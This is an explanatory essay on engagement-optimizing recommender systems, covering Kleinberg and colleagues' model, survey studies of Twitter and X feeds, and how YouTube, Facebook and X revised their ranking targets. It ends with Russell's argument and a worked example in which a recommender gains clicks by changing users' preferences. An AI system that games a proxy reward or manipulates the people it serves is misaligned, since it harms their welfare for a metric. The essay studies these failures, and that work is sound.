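Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform that infers what users want from their behaviour to a well-meaning party host whose guest finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, and the guest eats those too, while wishing the host would take the bowl away. In their mathematical model, the platform also aims to make its users better off, but it can observe only what they do. Assuming good intentions lets them study the mistake of inferring wants from behaviour separately from the profit motive.

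The user in the model scrolls through items one at a time and has two selves. The impulsive self finds each item tempting with probability p, and whenever it does, the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. With every item, the user also gives up W, the value of doing something else. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness" and q its "span".

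A session therefore has two phases. While the reflective self still wants to be there, the user views 1/(1−q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the user keeps scrolling only as long as the items are tempting. This adds p/(1−p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings no benefit. Adding the phases together gives

$$\text{utility} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad\quad \text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

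The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and won't do so if the expected utility is negative.

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1. The platform tries several changes to its feed:

| Feed | p | q | Items viewed | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat tempting | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Very tempting | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |

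The last two feeds both lengthen the average session from five items to eight. The very tempting feed cuts the user's utility from 5 to 2, while the one that stays interesting for longer raises it to 8. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish them.

If the platform keeps making the feed more tempting, sessions reach an average of ten items when p is 5/6. At that point the user's utility is zero, and if the feed becomes any more tempting, the user stops opening the app. Engineers would see session length rise steadily until the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever temptation is the only thing that varies, the feed with the longest sessions gives the user zero utility.

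More temptation can sometimes benefit users, because tempting items may also be more valuable. If v rose by 0.8 times p in the example, increasing p from 0 to 0.5 would raise both session length and utility from 5 to 6. Utility would start to fall only once p exceeded 0.5.

Engagement can also mislead even when users aren't tempted to keep watching, if content takes longer to deliver what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. If value per item (v) fell from 2 to 1.3 and span (q) rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the average session would double to ten items while utility fell from 5 to 3. They prove that, in their model, if the feed with the longest sessions is worse for the user than the best available feed, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and less value per item.

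The same analysis identifies conditions under which maximizing engagement works well. Suppose p never exceeds some small number α, and the value of every kind of content is within β of some typical value v₀. Then choosing the feed with the longest sessions costs the user at most

$$2\beta T + \frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha}$$

where T is the average session length on the best feed. With α and β both at 0.05, v₀ at 2 and T at 5, the loss is at most about 0.6, out of a possible utility of about 5. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Engagement also works if improvements in quality lengthen sessions and nothing else changes, as with the feed that stays interesting for longer. In a poster about the work, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the calculus tutorial with the most views might really be the best one.

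How well engagement ranking works can also differ between users of one site. Moehring estimated what would happen if Reddit's politics forum ranked posts to maximize each user's comments. People who usually commented on articles from credible publishers would keep doing so, while people who usually commented on articles from less credible ones would see and discuss even more of them. The estimate shows how an average over all users can hide a group for whom engagement ranking works badly, although credibility isn't the same as what a user wants on reflection.

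Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform survey its users to find out which situation it is in. The platform could ask how long people meant to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. On the very tempting feed, for example, users wanted to see five items and saw eight. The platform could also ask whether people are more satisfied after longer sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

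The model shows that higher engagement can coexist with lower welfare, but not how often it does. It also assumes that the reflective self is right about what the person wants, which defenders of revealed preference dispute. Because the model keeps the user's tastes fixed, all of the harm in the table comes from badly chosen content. The model therefore supports the claim that engagement is a poor proxy for welfare, but not the claim that recommenders change people's tastes.

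### What users want from their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users about the tweets in their own feeds. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each person then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like this one. Because people could return in later waves, they took part 1,730 times in all, according to team members Pandey and Milli.

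The recent tweets are a useful comparison because a person's feed may be full of anger only because they follow angry people. Any difference between the two sets comes from the ranking and the tweets it brought in from elsewhere, rather than from whom the person follows.

Overall, people said they liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly better than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (one standard deviation is the typical spread of the answers). For political tweets, they preferred the recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking.

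A chronological feed doesn't select tweets for quality, so beating it by 0.06 is a poor result for a system with so much data about each user. But the result doesn't show that people hate the system's feed.

The political tweets the algorithm chose were 0.75 standard deviations angrier, and the ranked tweets made readers feel worse about the other political side. Readers also reported more of every emotion the survey covered: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to improve readers' mood, since platforms test their algorithms for whether users come back.

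The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of roughly 20 available, that the person most wanted to see. Tweets in this stated-preference feed were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement feed, and fewer expressed hostility toward a political group. Most of that improvement came from showing fewer tweets by the other side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, but hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the stated-preference and engagement feeds.

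This result depends partly on the small pool of tweets. The engagement algorithm had picked half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from political opponents to choose from. The scoring was also coarse, because people could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", and the researchers broke ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they considerably reduced hostility toward the other side without adding tweets from the reader's own side.

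The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study recorded each feed at a single moment. Years of recommendations had also influenced which accounts people followed, so the chronological feed was not entirely independent of the algorithm. Milli and colleagues had funding from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, so this test of engagement came partly out of the alignment field.

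### Comparing a feed with a person's values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, which are much broader than whether they want to see a particular tweet. The survey covered 19 values from a widely used theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, societal security and concern for nature. In September and October 2024, a browser extension collected the participants' feeds, and a language model trained on human annotations labelled the values that each post expressed.

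The researchers compared each person's ranking of the 19 values with the values common in posts from accounts they followed, and with the values that X's "For You" feed tended to promote from among those posts. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation was 0.302 for followed accounts, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. For promoted posts, the average was −0.150 overall, −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. In a replication, the averages for promoted posts were −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans.

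These correlations are weak. A value of −0.150 is much closer to no correlation than to a perfect negative one, so it would be an exaggeration to say that X shows people the opposite of what they believe in. The algorithm tended to promote posts about tradition, security and following rules, and to demote posts about caring and dependability. Someone who ranks caring above everything else could still have opened X for news about an election that was only weeks away, and might have had no complaint about their feed.

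Participants thought the feed slightly favored their own values. The correlation between their values and the values they believed X promoted was 0.162 for Republicans and 0.031 for Democrats. Epstein and colleagues conclude that the misalignment is worse than people realize. Alternatively, a questionnaire about general values may miss some of what people like about a feed.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment with broadly similar results. People set sliders for the same 19 values, and their feeds were reordered to match. The new order was almost uncorrelated with the engagement order, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Yet people recognized the feed ranked by their own values only 72.6% of the time when they had set one value, and 61.5% when they had set several. Both figures are above chance, but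 evidently two feeds can rank posts very differently without looking very different to the reader.

The more useful part of the X study concerns the kinds of engagement. Epstein and colleagues recorded what people did in the 24 hours after the feed collection and compared it with their values:

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Reposts | 0.408 | 0.284 |
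| Replies | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People liked and reposted things that matched their values. Their replies didn't follow this pattern, presumably because people often reply to argue. According to code that Twitter released in 2023, the ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers suggest that Democrats, who see many posts they disagree with on X, argue with them and are then shown more such posts.

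The university's own news article, Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The figures for likes and reposts contradict that. If the researchers' explanation is right, the problem is one kind of engagement and the weight X gave it. A ranking based on reposts would probably have matched people's values much more closely.

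The explanation rests on little data. The researchers had 961 usable actions from 149 people, and 6.8% of the recorded actions were replies, so there were perhaps 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the mechanism causally. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) provides some support by quoting Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who said that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more such posts and had since changed how it predicts replies.

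### Are stated preferences just aspirations?

Defenders of engagement reply that survey answers can mislead. People may describe the person they would like to be, or say what they think the researcher wants to hear. An answer also commits them to nothing, whereas watching something takes time. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more for reasons like these, and Netflix reasoned similarly when it demoted its star ratings. On this view, people would soon abandon a feed based on what they say they prefer.

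The answers that Milli and colleagues collected seem fairly candid. People asked for fewer tweets from their political opponents and kept about as much hostility toward them. Someone who mainly wanted to impress a researcher would more likely have asked to hear from both sides.

Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and others, in which ranking by stated preference instead of engagement reduced the share of posts from people's own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be more deliberate than other kinds. Alternatively, people may be more willing to admit to it. The Facebook answers fit the aspirational reply better than the Twitter answers do.

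*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared the posts Americans aged 18 to 24 engaged with to those they said they wanted. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar posts in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources than to those from low-quality ones, but had not engaged with high-quality sources any more.

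The researchers counted someone as having a gap between engagement and stated preference if they engaged with a kind of low-quality post and then bid at most one of ten coins on it. Someone who bid one coin may still have wanted to see some of those posts. The researchers wanted to interview people about experiencing this gap, so they excluded four people who didn't show one. The gap among the 20 people they interviewed is therefore partly a result of this selection.

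In the interviews, each person arranged a feed from 15 real Facebook posts for one of three fictional young people: a liberal activist, an undecided independent or a conservative. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a feed that ranked the same posts by how much engagement they had originally received. The participants' feeds resembled this engagement feed even less than random orderings did. Participants put trustworthy sources near the top, and their feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement feed. One participant put Fox News and CNN side by side so that the reader wouldn't get only one kind of content.

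Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that ranking by stated preference need not create echo chambers, contrary to the worry raised by the Twitter study. But the Twitter users said what they wanted to see themselves, whereas the young adults decided what fictional readers ought to see. The researchers chose fictional readers partly so that people wouldn't feel judged on their own habits. People who plan a menu for a stranger will probably include more vegetables than they eat at home. A paid annotator who judges a response meant for another person is in a similar position.

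Four of the 20 people produced something close to the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, reasoning that a social media company wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable, so they favoured attention-grabbing posts. Lack of knowledge limits people's deliberate judgements as much as it limits their clicks.

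*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of the aspirational reply. The researchers first asked 898 people to rate how much they actually wanted to read each of several news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They trained models to predict both ratings from a person's reactions to other articles. They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new people, chosen by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference or at random. For example, the ideal-preference model was more likely to pick tips on personal finance, while the actual-preference model was more likely to pick a story about a paternity scandal.

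The main comparison covers 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. Participants could choose between the recommended article and a random one, but in the end everyone read the recommended article. Apart from the share who chose it, the results are averages on a seven-point scale:

| Measure | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
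| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Expected the recommendation to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Defenders of engagement are partly right, since people were less likely to choose the articles they ideally wanted and enjoyed them less. But people also said they were slightly more likely to use the service again and were willing to pay about 19% more for it. This combination of lower engagement and a better opinion afterwards is what one would expect from Kleinberg's two selves.

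People's reports that an article did them good don't quite prove that they were better off. Someone who thinks they should read about personal finance will probably also say that reading about it did them good. The gap between the two groups was 0.69 points before anyone had read the article and 0.71 points afterwards, so reading hardly changed it. Either people predicted the benefit very well, or both answers reflect a general opinion about what kind of article is good for people.

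Both models also learned from stated preferences. People could report that they actually wanted to read the scandal, and the higher share who chose such articles suggests that they were truthful. Since a survey can ask about ideals or about temptations, the designer has to decide which one the feed should serve, and can't settle that by collecting more data about clicks or ratings.

Khambatta and colleagues measured only whether people intended to return after a single article, not whether they kept coming back over months. Platforms are better able to measure long-term retention. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve it.

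## What deployed feeds were trained to maximize, and how companies revised it

Companies sometimes explain publicly why they stopped optimizing one signal and switched to another. Like medical case reports, these explanations can establish that a failure happened in a system with a huge number of users and what engineers tried next, but not how common such failures are, because companies choose which ones to describe and want to look good. Companies also rarely mention a control group, so a number that improved after a change might have improved anyway.

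### When clicks were the target

YouTube started building its recommender in 2008, when its homepage mostly showed everyone the same popular videos. By 2011 the company had noticed that people often clicked on a video without really watching it. *On YouTube's recommendation system* gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. The fan clicks on a thumbnail that appears to show footage, but the video is of someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The fan then tries another video and finds the same thing, yet a system that counts clicks records both as successes.

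In August 2012 YouTube told creators that its suggestions had been rewarding videos that attracted clicks, for example with thumbnails showing cleavage, and now favoured videos that kept people watching. YouTube had changed its suggestions in March and extended the change to search later in the year, as Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reported. Views immediately dropped by 20%, while watch time rose.

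The drop in views is more informative than the rise in watch time, which would be expected from any system that starts optimizing for watch time. The drop suggests that about a fifth of all views had depended on ranking by clicks. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reports YouTube's figure that watch time kept growing by 50% a year, but smartphones and a growing library of videos probably account for some of that growth.

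YouTube took the extra minutes as a sign that viewers were happier. It had a commercial reason to think so. In the same announcement, it noted that the average household watched several hours of television a day and that YouTube had "a lot of growing to do". Some creators were already making their videos shorter so that more viewers would reach the end, while others made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither would work, because it was counting how much a video added to the whole viewing session.

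LessWrong, a much smaller, non-profit discussion forum where many AI alignment researchers publish, had the same trouble with clicks as YouTube. *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* reports that when the site's developers tried a commercial recommendation engine, readers randomly assigned to the new recommendations clicked 20–30% more often than the control group. A developer then looked at the recommended posts and found that they were the most clickbait-like on the site, such as one called "If you weren't such an idiot...".

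The engine learned from clicks, whether people scrolled as far as the comments, and whether they voted on the post. Votes are explicit feedback, but they didn't help, because people rarely voted and gave clickbait-like posts at least as many votes as newer ones. The developers eventually fixed most of the problem with a quota that required half of the recommendations to be more than a year old, 30% to be between a month and a year old, and 20% to be less than a month old. They accepted the resulting drop in clicks.

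Because of the control group, this is better evidence than YouTube's that the recommender caused the extra clicks. The evidence that those clicks were bad for readers is thinner, since it comes from a developer's own opinion of the posts. (It is probably a good opinion. But the account mentions no survey of readers, and the developers went on judging the system by a mixture of click-through rate and their own inspection.)

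### How watch time enters the training formula

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, by Covington and Adams (2016), describes the system YouTube built around its new target. The system's ranking network learns from impressions, occasions when a video appeared on someone's screen.

The engineers wanted to predict watch time because ranking by clicks promoted deceptive videos that viewers didn't finish. *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017), a blog post about the paper, explains how they did it with only a small change to an ordinary click predictor. A click predictor gives each impression a score s and treats σ(s) as the probability of a click. YouTube's version gives each clicked impression a weight equal to the time T that the user spent watching, and each unclicked impression a weight of 1. For N similar impressions with k clicks, training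 then maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} T_i \ln\sigma(s) + (N-k)\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(s)\bigr)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

$$e^{s} = \frac{\sum_i T_i}{N-k} = \frac{\text{watch time per impression}}{1-\text{click rate}}$$

Most impressions don't lead to a click, so the denominator on the right is close to 1 and $e^s$ is roughly the watch time to expect from showing the video once. (The blog post calls the result a probability, but it can be larger than 1.)

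In an invented example, YouTube shows each of two videos 1,000 times:

| | Teasing video | Match highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Average minutes watched per click | 1 | 10 |
| $e^s$ without weights | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| $e^s$ with watch-time weights | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| True minutes per impression | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The weights turn the teasing video's almost three-to-one win into a nearly four-to-one loss, so they do remedy the tennis fan's problem.

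The weighted version also did much better than click prediction in the company's tests. But those tests scored rankings by watch time, so they showed only that the method predicts what it was designed to predict. The formula counts every minute equally, however attentive the viewer was, so it also rewards overlong instructional videos like those in Kleinberg and colleagues' example. It covers only the video being offered, whereas the 2012 announcement also mentioned later views in the session.

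### Asking viewers and sometimes overruling them

YouTube eventually acknowledged the problem with maximizing minutes watched. Its account, written by someone who had worked on the recommender for over a decade, gives the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. The company began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives four or five. A model predicts everyone else's ratings, and engineers check it against real ratings held out of its training data.

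The account omits how heavily the predicted ratings are weighted relative to clicks and minutes watched, and whether viewers became more satisfied afterwards. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, has argued that YouTube still puts engagement first. Between July 2020 and May 2021, volunteers in 91 countries flagged 3,362 videos they regretted watching for Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report*, and 71% of the reports concerned videos that YouTube had recommended. Recommendations bring in more of YouTube's viewing than search or subscriptions do, so without knowing their exact share, one can't tell whether people regret recommended videos any more often than others. The volunteers had also signed up to look for bad videos.

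YouTube doesn't want to recommend some videos even when viewers say they are very satisfied with them, such as videos claiming that the Earth is flat. It pays evaluators to judge whether videos are misleading or harmful, trains a model on their judgements, and demotes the videos the model flags. After YouTube introduced this kind of demotion in 2019, the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations outside their subscriptions fell by 70%. The demotion serves a goal largely separate from what users want, even on reflection, so better surveys wouldn't have made it unnecessary.

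According to the account, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, compared with having no limits. This result is harder to explain as public relations. If it is right, the old ranking was promoting videos that reduced the watch time it was supposed to maximize, presumably because they kept people watching for the next few minutes but put some people off coming back. The account doesn't describe how YouTube made the comparison, and half a percent is a small effect.

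### Comments and reshares at Facebook

Facebook's feed relied more on likes, comments and shares, which also misled the ranking, though they take more effort than a click and might seem safer. *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories*, written in 2015 by Facebook employees Tas and Chiraphadhanakul, describes how the ranking treated the many comments and reshares on viral hoaxes as signs of interest. Users told the company they would rather not see these hoaxes. Some of the comments may well have been from people pointing out that the story was false.

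Facebook tested its feed ranking by showing people two stories that could have appeared in their own feeds, asking which they would rather see, and checking whether the ranking had put that story higher. It was asking tens of thousands of people a day two years before Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on human comparisons.

But Facebook used the answers only to demote individual viral posts. If enough people preferred other posts to a particular viral one, the feed would show that post lower down for everybody. The announcement came out with the change and gives no figures on its effects.

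A year later, Mosseri, the executive in charge of the feed, described the ideal as the ten stories a person would choose after looking through thousands. But the feed still inferred those choices from behaviour. In *Building a Better News Feed for You*, he explains that someone who tends to like a sister's photos will see more of them near the top, and that hiding a story counts as a sign of less interest. He adds that showing people what interests them is good for business because they spend more time on the feed.

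In January 2018 Facebook changed its feed's main target to favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive viewing. Mark Zuckerberg announced the change and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The Wall Street Journal later described the scoring, using internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former employee. A like was worth one point, a reaction such as a heart or an angry face was worth five, and a substantial comment was worth 30. Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were shifting toward outrage to earn these points, and that misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts. The company replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions.

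That answer may be true, but it doesn't address what the researchers had found. Zuckerberg had accepted that people would spend less time on Facebook, so wanting to keep them scrolling doesn't fully explain why the company chose the new target. Comments were supposed to indicate that friends were talking to each other, but the score counted fights between strangers the same way.

The angry face is the clearest case. The Washington Post reported from the same documents that Facebook gradually reduced its weight and set it to zero in September 2020. Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were as active as before. Haugen and the newspapers selected these documents, so they aren't a fair sample of Facebook's research. They are still more credible than a company announcement, because the people who wrote them were reporting unwelcome findings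 to their managers.

In 2019 Facebook made surveys a regular part of its ranking. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) describes how the company asked people to list their closest friends and then looked for patterns in those friendships, such as being in the same photos, checking in at the same places and constantly commenting on the same posts. The feed uses these patterns to guess who the closest friends of other users are. Facebook also asked people which links, and later which photos and videos, were worth their time, and used the answers in the same way. In 2020 it added surveys about posts people didn't want to see and combined the answers with data on what they hid or reported.

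The surveys changed what the system was trying to predict, but it still based its predictions almost entirely on people's behaviour. Even its estimate of whether a link is worth someone's time depends partly on how much engagement the link has received. If people comment furiously on a worthless link, the model needs enough survey answers about similar links to learn that those comments don't indicate the link is worthwhile.

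### Inferring value from a rare complaint

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) used Twitter's existing data, rather than surveys, to estimate how strongly each kind of behaviour indicates that a person values a tweet. Engineers usually decide by hand how much weight to give each behaviour, and good weights go out of date. For instance, watching a video presumably became a weaker sign that a person valued the tweet once Twitter started playing videos automatically.

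"From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value" studies notifications that Twitter's software chose to send, such as one telling a user that several people they follow had liked a tweet. The paper treats whether the user valued the notification as a hidden yes-or-no variable. Its method needs an "anchor", a behaviour whose meaning is already known. The paper uses pressing the "See less often" button as the anchor and assumes that nobody who presses it values the notification.

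One such button can be enough. If every press comes from someone who didn't value the notification, then among notifications that received some behaviour b,

$$P(\text{not valued}\mid b)=\frac{P(\text{button}\mid b)}{P(\text{button}\mid b,\ \text{not valued})}$$

Suppose people press the button on 1% of all notifications, and half of all notifications are unwanted (the researchers assumed this half). People then press it on 2% of the unwanted ones. Suppose they press it on only 0.2% of the notifications they replied to. If the 2% rate also holds for unwanted notifications in this group, 10% of the group was unwanted, so a reply would indicate value with a probability of 90%.

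Clicks cause a complication, because people often click on a notification to find out what it is and only then decide to complain. Suppose they press the button on 1.2% of the notifications they clicked. Dividing by the usual 2% would suggest that 60% of clicked notifications were unwanted, so a click would count *against* a tweet. But if people who have clicked on something unwanted press the button 4% of the time, the unwanted share is only 30%. The same thing happened with the real data, from three days of notifications:

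| What the user did | Probability of value, ignoring that people click before complaining | Allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked in the notifications tab | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opened from the phone's home screen | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watched a video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Followed a link | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replied | 0.570 | 0.932 |

The right-hand column looks much more sensible, since watching a video is unlikely to be evidence of dislike. The model also captured combinations that a fixed set of weights would miss. For example, a long session in the app was strong evidence of value if the notification had brought the user there (0.906), but not if the user was already in the app and clicked (0.641).

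That correction required an estimate of how often people click on notifications they don't value. The researchers compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the others. If people clicked on 2% of random notifications and 5% of chosen ones, these assumptions would imply that they clicked on 8% of the ones they valued. The method was meant to separate clicks from value, but it attributes all of the extra clicks to value. The researchers warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks may get them for other reasons.

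The figure for replies may also be too high. Milli, Belli and Hardt note that people sometimes reply because a tweet made them angry. Someone busy arguing may not think to press "See less often", so the anchor doesn't capture their annoyance and the model treats the reply as near-certain evidence of value. A positive anchor wouldn't necessarily be more reliable. The researchers considered using likes, but found that people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation politely.

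They deliberately left out engagement figures, reasoning that engagement can't be used to judge a measure meant to differ from it. Instead, they checked whether the probabilities came out in a plausible order. They suggested comparing the results with survey answers and tracking whether more users complained or left, but the paper reports neither, so it doesn't establish that anyone got better notifications. The later audit of Twitter's main feed did survey users, but about a different ranking.

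### What the platforms say they rank on

X has published far more about its ranking than it used to. Its first code release of 2026 came on January 20, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, objected in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the weights and training data were missing, so the code explained little about why people saw particular posts. By May, the description in X (2026) listed 15 actions that a neural network predicts for each user and post. The list includes likes, replies, blocks and reports, but not survey answers. The score is the usual weighted sum of these predictions.

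The weights followed in August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian technology news article, gives these among others:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply, quote or direct message | 5 |
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

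X added a note the next day explaining that it multiplies each weight by the probability of that action, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Some readers had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Suppose a user has a 4% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying, a 0.1% chance of pressing "Not interested" and a 0.003% chance of reporting it. The like adds 0.020 to the score and the reply adds 0.050, while "Not interested" subtracts 0.043 and the report subtracts 0.007. The two complaints cancel about 70% of what the like and reply add, even though the user will almost certainly make neither.

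So explicit negative feedback has real influence on X. Among positive signals, a reply still counted ten times as much as a like in August, down from as much as 27 times in the 2023 code. Part of that gap makes up for replies being rarer. Still, X's weights favour replies over the likes and reposts that Epstein and colleagues found closer to people's values.

Even complete weights wouldn't show how the ranking affects people's feeds. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* made this point about the 2023 code, which multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. The reach of those tweets could have grown by more or less than that, because a higher score changes who sees a tweet and how people react to it, and those reactions change later scores. Only the company could find out, by running an experiment. According to Social Media Today, X says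 the newer releases are meant to let people check whether the platform is limiting their reach and why they see particular posts. The code can't show whether users are glad to have seen those posts.

YouTube and Facebook name the signals their feeds use without giving the weights. YouTube lists clicks, watch time, survey responses, shares, likes and dislikes. Facebook's announcements describe a similar mixture, plus hides and reports. TikTok said in 2020 that finishing a long video is a strong sign of interest, and that its feed also responds to likes, shares, comments and a "not interested" button. *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, a WIRED article by researchers, describes their work with Meta employees on an experimental Facebook feed that responds to volunteers' direct feedback over several months. That experiment would provide better evidence than any of these announcements.

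All of these companies added explicit signals to correct a behavioural one, but none describes giving up behavioural signals. The obvious reason is that behaviour provides more data, since most people never fill in a survey. The companies also had to keep changing their corrections because each measure failed in a different way. People click before they know what they are getting, keep watching things they later regret, and comment on posts that infuriate them. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others, and Facebook's fix for passive viewing made the anger worse, according to its own researchers.

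X is still adjusting its weights. The commentator Peter Mick reads each release of the code with the help of an AI model. In early December 2026, Mick reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "Not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72, and that the weight on a like had risen to 0.708. The penalty has become slightly milder relative to likes, because one expected "Not interested" now cancels about 79 expected likes, compared with 86 in August.

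The code in the same release checks posts for labels that mark them as fishing for replies, shares or clicks. If a post is labelled as fishing for replies, the replies X expects it to get are supposed to add nothing to its score. Mick couldn't confirm that this rule is active, because one of its switches isn't in the public code. If the rule is active, X has kept predicted replies in the score and now relies on a second AI system to catch posts that exploit them.

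## Theory and simulation: when a recommender gains by changing its users

Every failure described so far can happen to users whose tastes never change. The tennis fan who clicked on a misleading thumbnail wanted Wimbledon highlights before the click and still wanted them afterwards. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell claims that a recommender trained on clicks has another way to raise its score: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." (The forum post *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* quotes the passage at length and doubts that it describes today's systems.)

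Russell's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers reward a recommender for clicks.
2. A recommender gets more clicks from predictable users, because it can show them items they are likely to click on.
3. What people see can make them more predictable, for example by making their political views more extreme.
4. A system that learns to maximize clicks will therefore learn to make its users more predictable.

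To see why predictability would help, suppose a user would click on politics on 40% of visits, sport on 30% and cooking on 30%. A feed with room for one item can get a click on at most 40% of visits. If the user's interests narrow until politics accounts for 80%, the same feed can get twice as many clicks. The recommender gains only if the user predictably clicks, since someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable too. Political extremity may or may not make a user's clicks more reliable. A committed partisan might open every story about the other side's scandals, or might trust two publications and ignore the rest of the feed.

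Even if a recommender would gain by changing its users, it still has to learn this. Its training must credit a recommendation with clicks that come days or weeks later. The system must also have tried recommendations that change people, or learned from the logs of earlier systems that did, and the effect must be large enough to stand out from the noise. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports that many deployed systems learn only from short-term responses, but it also describes work at Spotify to optimize recommendations for listening that develops over months.

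### A two-step example

Suppose a news app shows a user one item a day for two days. It can show a familiar item, which the user clicks with probability 0.5. Or it can start with a provocative item, which the user clicks with probability 0.2 but which makes them more interested in a topic the app has plenty of items about. The next day, they click an item about that topic with probability 0.9.

| First item | Expected clicks, day 1 | Expected clicks, day 2 | Total |
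|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Provocative | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

A myopic recommender maximizes only the next response, so it shows the familiar item, while a long-horizon recommender maximizes the total and shows the provocative one. Long-horizon systems often discount later rewards. If a click on day 2 is worth γ times a click on day 1, the provocative item has the higher discounted total when 0.2 + 0.9γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ, which requires γ to be above 0.75.

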